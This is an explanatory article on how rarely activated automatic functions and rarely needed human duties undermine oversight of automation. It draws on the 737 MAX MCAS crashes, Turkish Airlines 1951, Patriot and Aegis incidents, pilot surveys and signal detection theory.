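# How rarely used functions undermine human oversight of automation, and how to design against it

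## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Human oversight of automation means that people supervise, correct or overrule machines that carry out tasks on their own. Airlines, chemical plants, carmakers and armies have relied on it for decades, and developers of AI agents (programs that take a series of actions by themselves to reach a goal) now do too. It rests on the assumption that a person who is watching will catch the machine's mistakes. That assumption can hold for a system nearly all of the time and still fail for one part of it, often one that is seldom used. Designers and regulators may then wrongly believe that somebody is in charge of that part.

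The usual vocabulary for oversight comes from control engineering. A control loop is the cycle of sensing the state of a process, comparing it with a goal and acting to close the gap. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and a driver does it for the car's position in its lane. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase "human in the loop" as early as 1965, in a NASA review that sorted control systems into those with a person in the loop and those without. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, report that a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control mentioned leaving the controller "out of the loop". The term "on the loop", for a person who only watches, came later.

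A person is *in the loop* when the system waits for that person's decision before it acts. For example, a car's navigation system may propose a faster route but change nothing until the driver accepts. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a distance from the car ahead, brakes without the driver's approval, but the driver can override it with a pedal. A person is *out of the loop* when the system acts and no person can change the result in time, as when an airbag inflates.

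Whether a person is out of the loop in this sense depends on what they can do, regardless of the role described in the design documents. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into the same three groups, but it counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

Merat and colleagues, a group of researchers and car industry engineers, define the terms differently, by the driver's engagement rather than the driver's power over the outcome. A driver is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, on the loop when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these three states as regions on a continuum. An alert driver watching a function that acts too fast to stop is on the loop by their definition,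 but out of it by a definition based on outcome. The outcome matters more for safety, though a driver who is not paying attention will rarely have much power over it.

### The label belongs to a function or a mode

Asking whether a human is in the loop makes sense only for a *function*, meaning one task that a system performs, considered on its own. The question has no good answer for a whole car, because the answer is different for the navigation, the cruise control and the airbag.

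DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should drop the loop vocabulary, partly because the label depends on which tasks one includes in the loop. With adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, including steering and deciding when to switch the cruise control on. If the process is only keeping speed and distance, the driver is on the loop. Military cases are less clear. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot would give them broad orders. One could say that pilot is on the loop, but DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

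This objection is much weaker once the speaker names the function, because other people can check a claim such as "The driver is on the loop for following distance." DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum for what the person must contribute, so a supervisor who approves everything unread still counts as in the loop. That objection is harder to answer, and only a test of whether the supervisor can change the outcome would settle it.

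The label can also change while the function stays the same. A *mode* is a state of the system with its own behaviour, limits and division of work between person and machine. Merat and colleagues expect many cars to have several modes of driving automation, with either the driver or the system switching between them during a trip. Automatic steering might need no supervision on one stretch of road and constant supervision on the next. The car looks the same to a driver who missed the switch because it is still steering itself.

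The best-known scheme for describing such divisions of work is the set of six levels, from 0 to 5, in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International. Three of them matter most here, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator, describes them in plain terms:

- **Level 2:** the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the person is still the driver and must monitor throughout.
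- **Level 3:** the system drives, and the person must be available to take over when it can no longer continue.
- **Level 4:** the system drives within a limited service area and does not need a human driver there.

SAE assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged at a given moment, so a car can operate at different levels during one trip. The level also describes the role the design gives the person. In SAE's terms, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A buyer can therefore learn from the level what the designers expect of people, but not how well people meet those expectations.

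SAE leaves functions such as automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control out of the scheme because they intervene only for a moment and do not take over any part of driving on a sustained basis. This is sensible for a scheme about who is driving, but it means that nobody can tell from a car's level how its rarest and most abrupt functions behave, or whether the driver could overrule them.

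### Two ways for oversight to go missing

An *unsupervised function* is a part of a supervised system that runs automatically and whose result no one can change in time. For example, some flight-control functions, like the one on the Boeing 737 MAX, activate only near a stall. Pilots who have never seen such a function activate may have too little time to work out what is moving the aircraft.

A *rare human duty*, by contrast, is a task left to a person but needed so seldom that the system usually runs well without it. A hands-free driving system may handle a commute for months and still leave the driver to brake at high speed for a stopped vehicle, as in the crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise.

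Leaving a person out of the loop is not a defect in itself, and neither is giving them a duty they rarely perform. An airbag deploys without anyone's approval, so its safety has to come from something else, such as reliable sensors or a limit on what it can do. A rare duty is fairly harmless if the system can stop and wait when no one responds. The danger comes from counting on a person who is in no position to act. Ordinary operation does little to expose that mistake, because months of smooth running don't test a function that never activated or a driver who never had to brake.

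Overall figures also hide the problem. If a person approves 9,990 of the 10,000 actions a system performs, its owner can truthfully call it 99.9% supervised, even if nobody approved any of the irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The figure would be the same if the ten unapproved actions were font changes, so it cannot show by itself whether the system is safe.

Weighting the actions by the cost of a mistake gives a very different picture of how much people supervise. If, purely for illustration, an ordinary mistake costs $1 to fix and an irreversible one costs $10,000, the 9,990 approved actions put $9,990 at risk and the ten unapproved ones put $100,000 at risk. Assuming both kinds of action are equally likely to go wrong, the actions people supervise make up 99.9% of the total but account for only about 9% of the expected cost of mistakes.

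The same arithmetic applies to tasks that people rarely have to do. If a car handles 9,990 of 10,000 situations by itself, its record in those situations can't be used to predict how well the driver will handle the other ten. If anything, the record is a reason for concern, because the driver has had so little practice.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why a duty becomes harder when it is rarely performed. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the operator, but leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the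 automation and taking over when it fails, so the operator loses the easy part of the job but keeps the hard part. A later paper, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), interprets Bainbridge's "irony" as a solution that expands the problem.

An operator who once ran a plant by hand but has since spent years watching a computer run it loses physical skill, especially the feel for how much to adjust and when. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. After years of monitoring, the operator is closer to the novice. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions and more skill than usual. The operator may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections.

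Diagnosis suffers similarly, because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Someone who controls a process by hand also knows what it is doing, what it will probably do next, and what to try if it drifts. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control so that they can build up this knowledge. Someone who has to take over suddenly must either act on very little information or spend time catching up.

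Bainbridge thinks it may be impossible for an operator to monitor an automated system properly. The owner installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so more quickly, nobody can follow its decisions step by step in real time, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also mask a growing fault by correcting for it, until the fault is too large to correct.

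Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training those people.

Bainbridge argues from practice and other people's research, so she gives no estimate of how large these effects are. Her argument also matters more for some processes than others. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically, and the operator's fading skill then matters much less. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. The ironies apply most strongly where a person has time to act but little time to catch up, and the process cannot be stopped. Her example is an aircraft in the air.

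### Complacency, confusion, surprise and poor takeovers

Researchers use four easily confused terms for what goes wrong between people and automation. The terms describe a habit, a belief, an event and a level of performance.

*Automation complacency* is the habit of checking automation less often than its possible failures warrant, with worse performance as a result. Rarely checking a harmless device would not count. The word suggests laziness, which is a little unfair, because a busy person may have good reasons for looking elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

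*Mode confusion* is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what the active mode does. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes it as a mismatch between how a system behaves and the user's mental model, or working idea, of how it behaves.

An *automation surprise* is an event in which the automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. It can come well after the confusion that led to it. In a case that Bredereke and Lankenau recount, the captain of an MD-88 airliner set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. An adjustment to the vertical speed disarmed that setting without the captain's knowledge, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. The confusion began when the setting was disarmed, but the surprise came at 5,000 feet. Surprise can also occur without mode confusion, for instance when a faulty sensor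 triggers an action in a mode that the crew has identified correctly.

The delay matters because crews seldom discover the mismatch from their displays. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, which may leave too little time to recover. They consider surprises most likely when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing is weak. An automatic function that seldom activates easily meets the first two conditions, since it starts by itself and its users have had few chances to learn how it behaves, while the designer determines how much feedback it gives.

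The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is the poorer performance of people who must take over a task that automation has been doing. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) explain in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that such people may detect a failure late or miss it, and may then struggle to decide whether and how to intervene. They attribute the problem to complacency and declining vigilance. Bainbridge's argument suggests that lack of practice is also a cause, and that it can make an operator take over badly even after watching attentively all day and knowing which mode is active.

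## Automatic functions that act rarely and unseen

An unsupervised function can cause an accident through a series of steps, most of which are harmless by themselves:

1. The condition that triggers the function seldom occurs, so few operators have ever seen it act.
2. When the condition does occur, or a faulty sensor falsely indicates it, the function acts without asking anyone.
3. Its action looks like something more familiar, or no display shows it.
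4. The safety analysis assumed that the operator would respond quickly and correctly.
5. The operators never trained for it.

Years before any accident, designers make an assumption about how the operator will respond to a fault, and that assumption probably causes the most harm. If they expect a pilot to correct the fault within seconds, they can rate it as fairly mild, and it then doesn't seem to need a second sensor, a page in the manual or a training session. The pilot can end up as the main protection against a fault that nobody has described to them.

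### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. An aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too large. To counter this nose-up tendency, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was high. Boeing did not expect crews to encounter these conditions together in normal operation.

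Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a left-side sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack on both flights and MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

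Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. On flight 610 the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and the difference was already present during the takeoff roll. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on flight 610, concludes that this design left the aircraft open to a single failure.

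The pilots' normal response also set MCAS off again. When the control column feels heavy, a pilot trims by pressing a switch that moves the stabilizer until the force goes away. Trimming stopped MCAS but also reset it, and if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. If the pilot trimmed back less than MCAS had trimmed forward, the stabilizer ended each cycle further nose-down. Boeing had originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the end of its travel.

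Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which was to turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed, then started again after a pause. This looked more like the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabilizer by itself. The captain who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the evening before the crash mistook MCAS for that system and reported that the speed trim was "running to the wrong direction". Pulling back on the column normally interrupts a nose-down trim command, but Boeing had designed MCAS to disable that feature while it was operating.

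Little in the cockpit helped the pilots identify the problem. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS. The certified design included a message to warn when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT thinks the missing message hampered the mechanics as well as the pilots, because the troubleshooting procedure for that message includes checking the sensor values. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran continuously after takeoff, and its noise may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

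### Three seconds on paper

Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. It also assumed that they would easily recognise an uncommanded movement, trim away the force at once and follow the procedures they had memorised. On this basis it rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

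KNKT compared these assumptions with the flight recorder data from flight 610 and flight 043, the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault and landed safely.

| Response | Boeing's assumption | Flight 043 (landed) | Flight 610 (crashed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull back on the column | Within 3 seconds | 2–3 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Trim away the force | Immediately | Inconsistently | After 10 seconds the first time, 8 the second |
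| Turn off the electric trim | Available but not required | After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations | Never |

Three seconds was a reasonable estimate of how soon a pilot would pull on the column, but pulling only countered the effect of MCAS. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to work out that the stabilizer was moving by itself and that a checklist for a different-looking fault applied. One crew took nearly four minutes to do this, and the other crew never did.

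Boeing's simulator tests could hardly have revealed the difference because, the NTSB found, Boeing produced the fault by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating the bad sensor that might cause it. The test pilots therefore faced a turning trim wheel and a heavy column, while the airline crews also had a stick shaker and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim out each one.

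The two investigations differ on whether the tests covered the larger 2.5-degree movement. KNKT says they never did, while NTSB reports that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the same rating. Either way, the rating of "major" meant Boeing did not have to carry out the two more rigorous analyses that would have traced the effects of a single sensor failure.

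Boeing used the same reasoning in March 2016 when it proposed removing MCAS from the crew operations manual and from the table of differences that determines training. It argued that MCAS was automatic, ran in the background and called for no new procedure, and the FAA agreed. KNKT believes that crews would have had a better chance of coping if they had known about MCAS.

On flight 610 the captain held the aircraft up by trimming against MCAS, which activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the trim. The first officer's trim inputs were too short, so the stabilizer moved further nose-down with each cycle. The pull needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow, and the aircraft dived.

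MCAS went through all five steps. Comparing the two sensors is the change most likely to have prevented both crashes, because their readings differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, lists the reliance on a single sensor as its first safety issue and the repeated activation as its second.

A stricter rating might not have forced Boeing to use both sensors. US rules allow a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimates, from a single failure, that the MAX has one sensor failure per million hours, which would meet the first limit but not the second. The 737 fleet had 25 stall warnings during or shortly after takeoff, mostly caused by these sensors, in over 240 million hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, almost exactly the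 stricter limit. The stronger argument for the stricter rating is that it would have made Boeing trace the effects of a sensor failure.

### Were the pilots and mechanics to blame?

KNKT lists nine contributing factors for flight 610. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) emphasises that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the crash. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that the investigators blamed weak training, poor crew coordination and inadequate maintenance as well as MCAS.

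Many failures contributed to the crash of flight 610. A US repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the replacement sensor. The engineer who fitted it in Denpasar did not record the test values, and later gave investigators photographs of a different aircraft as evidence of the test. After flight 043, the captain did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log. On flight 610, the first officer took minutes to find the right checklist, and his training records already showed difficulty handling the aircraft. The crew never declared an emergency, so the controller kept giving them new headings to fly.

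The safe landing of flight 043 shows that the crew's actions could make a difference, but that crew had help most crews would lack. The captain knew that the sensor had just been replaced, and an off-duty pilot in a spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving.

Earlier 737s are a better test of how much the design mattered. Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 include 27 flights of 737s with a stall warning during or soon after takeoff. Eighteen returned to the airport, three diverted, five flew on to their destination, and the crew's decision on the other is unknown. Only the aircraft on flight 043 had MCAS. The list omits flight 610, so it can't be a complete record of crashes, but it suggests that ordinary crews usually cope with a false stall warning when nothing is moving the stabilizer at the same time.

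The Ethiopian crash is a partial test of whether telling pilots about MCAS would have been enough. A week and a half after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual that described the effects of a bad sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them after the second activation. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and according to the preliminary findings the crew could not trim it by hand. They had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before impact the electric trim appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

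*Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that the Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause of the crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises their view that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. The NTSB called the finding about missing documentation misleading, since Boeing had sent information on MCAS to every operator four months earlier. It also said that a bird had probably knocked off part of the sensor. Both sides may be partly right, because a crew can know which switch to use and still reach it too late.

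The international pilots' federation IFALPA wants pilots to stay aware of every system that affects the flight path and to be able to override it instantly. MCAS nominally met the second demand, because pilots could stop or reverse each of its movements with the trim switches. The designers could therefore regard the pilots as on the loop, but the crew of flight 610 spent several minutes overriding MCAS without knowing that it existed.

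### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

In the MCAS crashes, no display showed which function was acting. In February 2009, the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, an older Boeing 737-800, had such a display, but what it showed seemed normal. The aircraft crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people aboard.

The Dutch Safety Board traced the accident to the left-hand radio altimeter, an instrument that uses radio waves to measure height above the ground. At nearly 2,000 feet, it gave a height of minus 8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, relied on that altimeter and switched to the mode it uses just before touchdown, closing the throttles. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked properly, so it kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path as the aircraft slowed.

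The display showed the word "RETARD", meaning that the autothrottle was reducing power. The crew had joined the approach path from above and needed to lose both height and speed, so they had reason to expect low power. The message became suspicious only once the speed had fallen to its target and the throttles stayed closed. By then the pilots were busy with the landing checklist, and nobody noticed the speed until the stick shaker went off below 500 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, closed the throttles again. The aircraft had stalled by the time the crew applied full power.

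This case fits the five steps less neatly. Closing the throttles is routine in an automatic landing, and only the height was unusual. The pilots knew the mode but had no warning in their manuals that a fault in the left altimeter could trigger it in the air. The case still involved an assumption about the human response, because Boeing knew of similar faults and had concluded that pilots would get enough warning to recover.

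Comparing the two altimeters would have broken the chain, because they differed by almost 2,000 feet. So would obeying the airline's own rule, which required the crew to abandon the approach if it was not stable at 1,000 feet. This is a serious objection to blaming only the automation, and the Dutch Safety Board criticised the crew for continuing. The rule also had an advantage over any improvement in the display, as it would have saved the aircraft without anyone having to work out what was wrong. (Display design is the subject of a later section.)

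### Patriot and Aegis

In an air defence system, the same chain of events can end with someone approving a mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's ground-based Patriot missile system with the US Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both can classify an approaching object and fire at it while a person watches and can halt the engagement. Both also have a semi-automatic mode, in which the system identifies threats but a person must order the shot.

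During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and shot them down, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues count a third friendly-fire incident, in which friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because operators have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given operators confidence in it. According to Kahn and colleagues, all this taught operators to react quickly and trust the system.

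In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. Taking the system out of automatic mode would not have been enough, because the operator accepted the classification that needed checking.

Most of the steps were present here too. Friendly aircraft rarely matched the system's criteria for a threat, but when one did, the display showed it as an enemy. The Army relied on operators to catch such errors but trained them mainly for speed. Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, the operators knew about the function and expected it to act, and in semi-automatic mode it needed their approval to act.

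The change most likely to have helped is a rule that operators must confirm an object's identity from a second source, such as another radar or unit, before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. The check would take time, and the delay could be fatal if the object were a missile. A single remedy is also less certain to work here than in the aviation cases. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the incidents in 2005 and blamed a series of human and technical failures, including Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software.

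The Navy gives people more of the work. Several trained sailors help identify each object, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment used to query an aircraft's identity may be faulty, and advises getting as many air units as possible onto the contact. But it also says that if time is short and the right reply does not come, the crew must assume that the aircraft is an enemy, which favours firing.

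In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a ship equipped with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had been warned of a possible attack. More human control would not have prevented this accident, because the crew, not Aegis, misidentified the aircraft.

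These incidents are not enough to conclude that either service has the safer approach. They happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting, and Kahn and colleagues don't report how many decisions each system got right.

### How often milder surprises occur

Accident reports contain little information about how often automation surprises a crew that then lands normally. De Boer and Hurts's *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, estimates about three surprises a year per pilot, or roughly one every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, meaning that the aircraft was in the wrong place or doing the wrong thing.

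The researchers recruited pilots through their union, pilots' websites and preflight briefings. They asked each pilot about the last time he or she had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, only one reported damage to the aircraft. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

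Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, asked 145 pilots about the narrower problem of mode confusion. The pilots reported an average of about two cases each in the previous year, although a third reported none. Most said their latest case had not affected the flight, but 40 had to correct the vertical path and 12 reported an unstable approach and a go-around. One ticked "accident" but gave no details.

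Pilots found the modes that control height and speed together the most confusing, and they thought mode confusion was most likely during descent, approach and go-arounds. Albano and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether one manufacturer's aircraft are more confusing than another's, because the sample came largely from groups linked to one airline and 81% of the pilots flew the Boeing 737.

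Both surveys depend on what pilots noticed, remembered and were willing to report. They are enough to establish that surprises are common and usually minor, but the exact rates are uncertain. For example, one Brazilian pilot described mode confusion as rare but reported more than 20 cases in a year.

Self-reports are weaker evidence of how well crews detect their own confusion. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, and only 7% credited an alert. De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which analyses the same answers, takes this as evidence that pilots can spot a mismatch without outside help. But the survey could not capture confusion that nobody noticed, so the true share that pilots catch must be lower than 89%.

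Pilots' accounts of the causes are also hard to interpret. De Boer and Dekker argue that surprises come mainly from gaps in pilots' knowledge of a complicated system, and less from excessive trust in it. Yet the cause pilots named most often, in 63% of cases, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable. They may be right, but this is their interpretation of the pilots' answers. The paper also reports that only 12% mentioned excessive trust or complacency, but that is 12% of the 315 reasons given. As a share of the 180 surprises it is 21%, so the survey is weaker evidence against complacency than it first appears.

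Neither survey provides much evidence about functions as rare as MCAS. The Dutch pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours, and very roughly 1.5 million hours in total. If a false stall warning after takeoff occurs about once in 10 million hours, as Boeing's records suggest, the expected number across all their careers combined is 0.15.

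## Why people stop watching automation that seldom fails

Surveys reveal little about very rare failures, so most of the evidence on monitoring comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers decide when the automation will fail. People in these experiments miss many failures when they have other work to do, and they would miss some of them even if they paid full attention.

### Monitoring alongside other tasks

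In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first empirical evidence that automation can make people monitor badly. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. In the multi-task version, they did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with engine faults. They were supposed to catch the faults the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

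After about 20 minutes, participants monitoring a routine with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than those monitoring one whose reliability varied. Gouraud and colleagues report in their 2017 review that people caught over 70% of engine faults when they did the whole job by hand. Participants whose only task was monitoring the routine detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so the problem depended on having other tasks to do.

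This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't establish that people watch more reliable automation less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites more direct evidence from an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people working by hand.

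Real automation usually fails much less often than these routines did. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996 by letting the automation fail only once, either early or late in the session. People were more likely to miss the failure when it came late. This design gives only one yes-or-no result per person, so it can't measure detection rates very precisely.

Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. Two research teams moved that task to the centre of the screen, but neither eliminated the problem. Professionals can miss failures in the same way. Gouraud and colleagues recount the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, whose crew concentrated on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

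### Rare targets are easy to miss

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study that didn't involve automation, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect matters for oversight because an operator who checks automation is also looking for something that is hardly ever there.

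Experts are susceptible too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammographers missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. The settings may have differed in other ways, but the cases were the same, so the gap can't be due to some cancers being harder to see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also lists airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards as affected, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

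Detection can fall much further when a particular target is extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 prohibited items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An overall detection rate would not show this difference.

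These results may not transfer exactly to operators. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, whereas traditional vigilance experiments use brief signals. Operators watching automation can face both kinds of signal, such as a wrong altitude that stays on the display for a while and a mode change that may appear only for a moment.

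### Why rarity alone lowers detection

Signal detection theory explains how the rarity of faults can cause even attentive observers to miss them. It distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well an observer can tell a fault from normal operation, from the *threshold*, how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a fault.

Suppose each case gives the observer a number *x*, the strength of the evidence for a fault. When all is well, *x* follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When there is a fault, the curve has the same shape but its centre is at *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), which measures sensitivity. The other quantities are:

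- *p*, the share of cases that are faults
- *C*ₘ, the cost of a miss
- *C*ₐ, the cost of a false alarm
- *c*, the threshold above which the observer reports a fault
- Φ(*z*), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*

An ideal observer, meaning one who keeps the expected cost as low as possible, reports a fault when staying silent would cost more on average than speaking up. That is true when the evidence favours a fault by a ratio of more than (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*ₐ/*C*ₘ. For these two bell curves, the ratio at any *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

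*c* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*ₐ/*C*ₘ]

The hit rate, or share of faults the observer reports, is Φ(*d′* − *c*). The false alarm rate is Φ(−*c*).

When *d′* = 2, costs are equal and half of the cases are faults, the logarithm is zero, the threshold is 1 and the hit rate is Φ(1), or about 84%. If only 1% are faults, the logarithm is ln 99, or about 4.6, which raises the threshold to 3.3 and lowers the hit rate to about 10%, even though the observer's eyesight and effort are the same.

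| Share of faults | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

If 100 of 10,000 cases are faults and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal observer misses about 90 faults and raises about five false alarms, making about 95 errors. Someone who never looked and never reported a fault would make 100. Under these conditions, watching prevents only about five errors, which may be why it is so hard to persuade people to do it.

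Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is unrealistic where a missed fault can kill people. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal observer catches 84 of the 100 faults but also raises about 1,580 false alarms, or 19 for every fault caught. A later section covers how people respond to frequent false alarms. Making faults easier to recognise works better. Raising *d′* from 2 to 3, with both errors still equally bad, lifts the hit rate from 10% to 49% with only about 12 false alarms. Keeping *d′* at 2 and treating a miss as ten times as bad gives a similar hit rate but nearly 160 false alarms.

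Real searchers move their threshold roughly as the theory predicts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rarer, people make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal monetary rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

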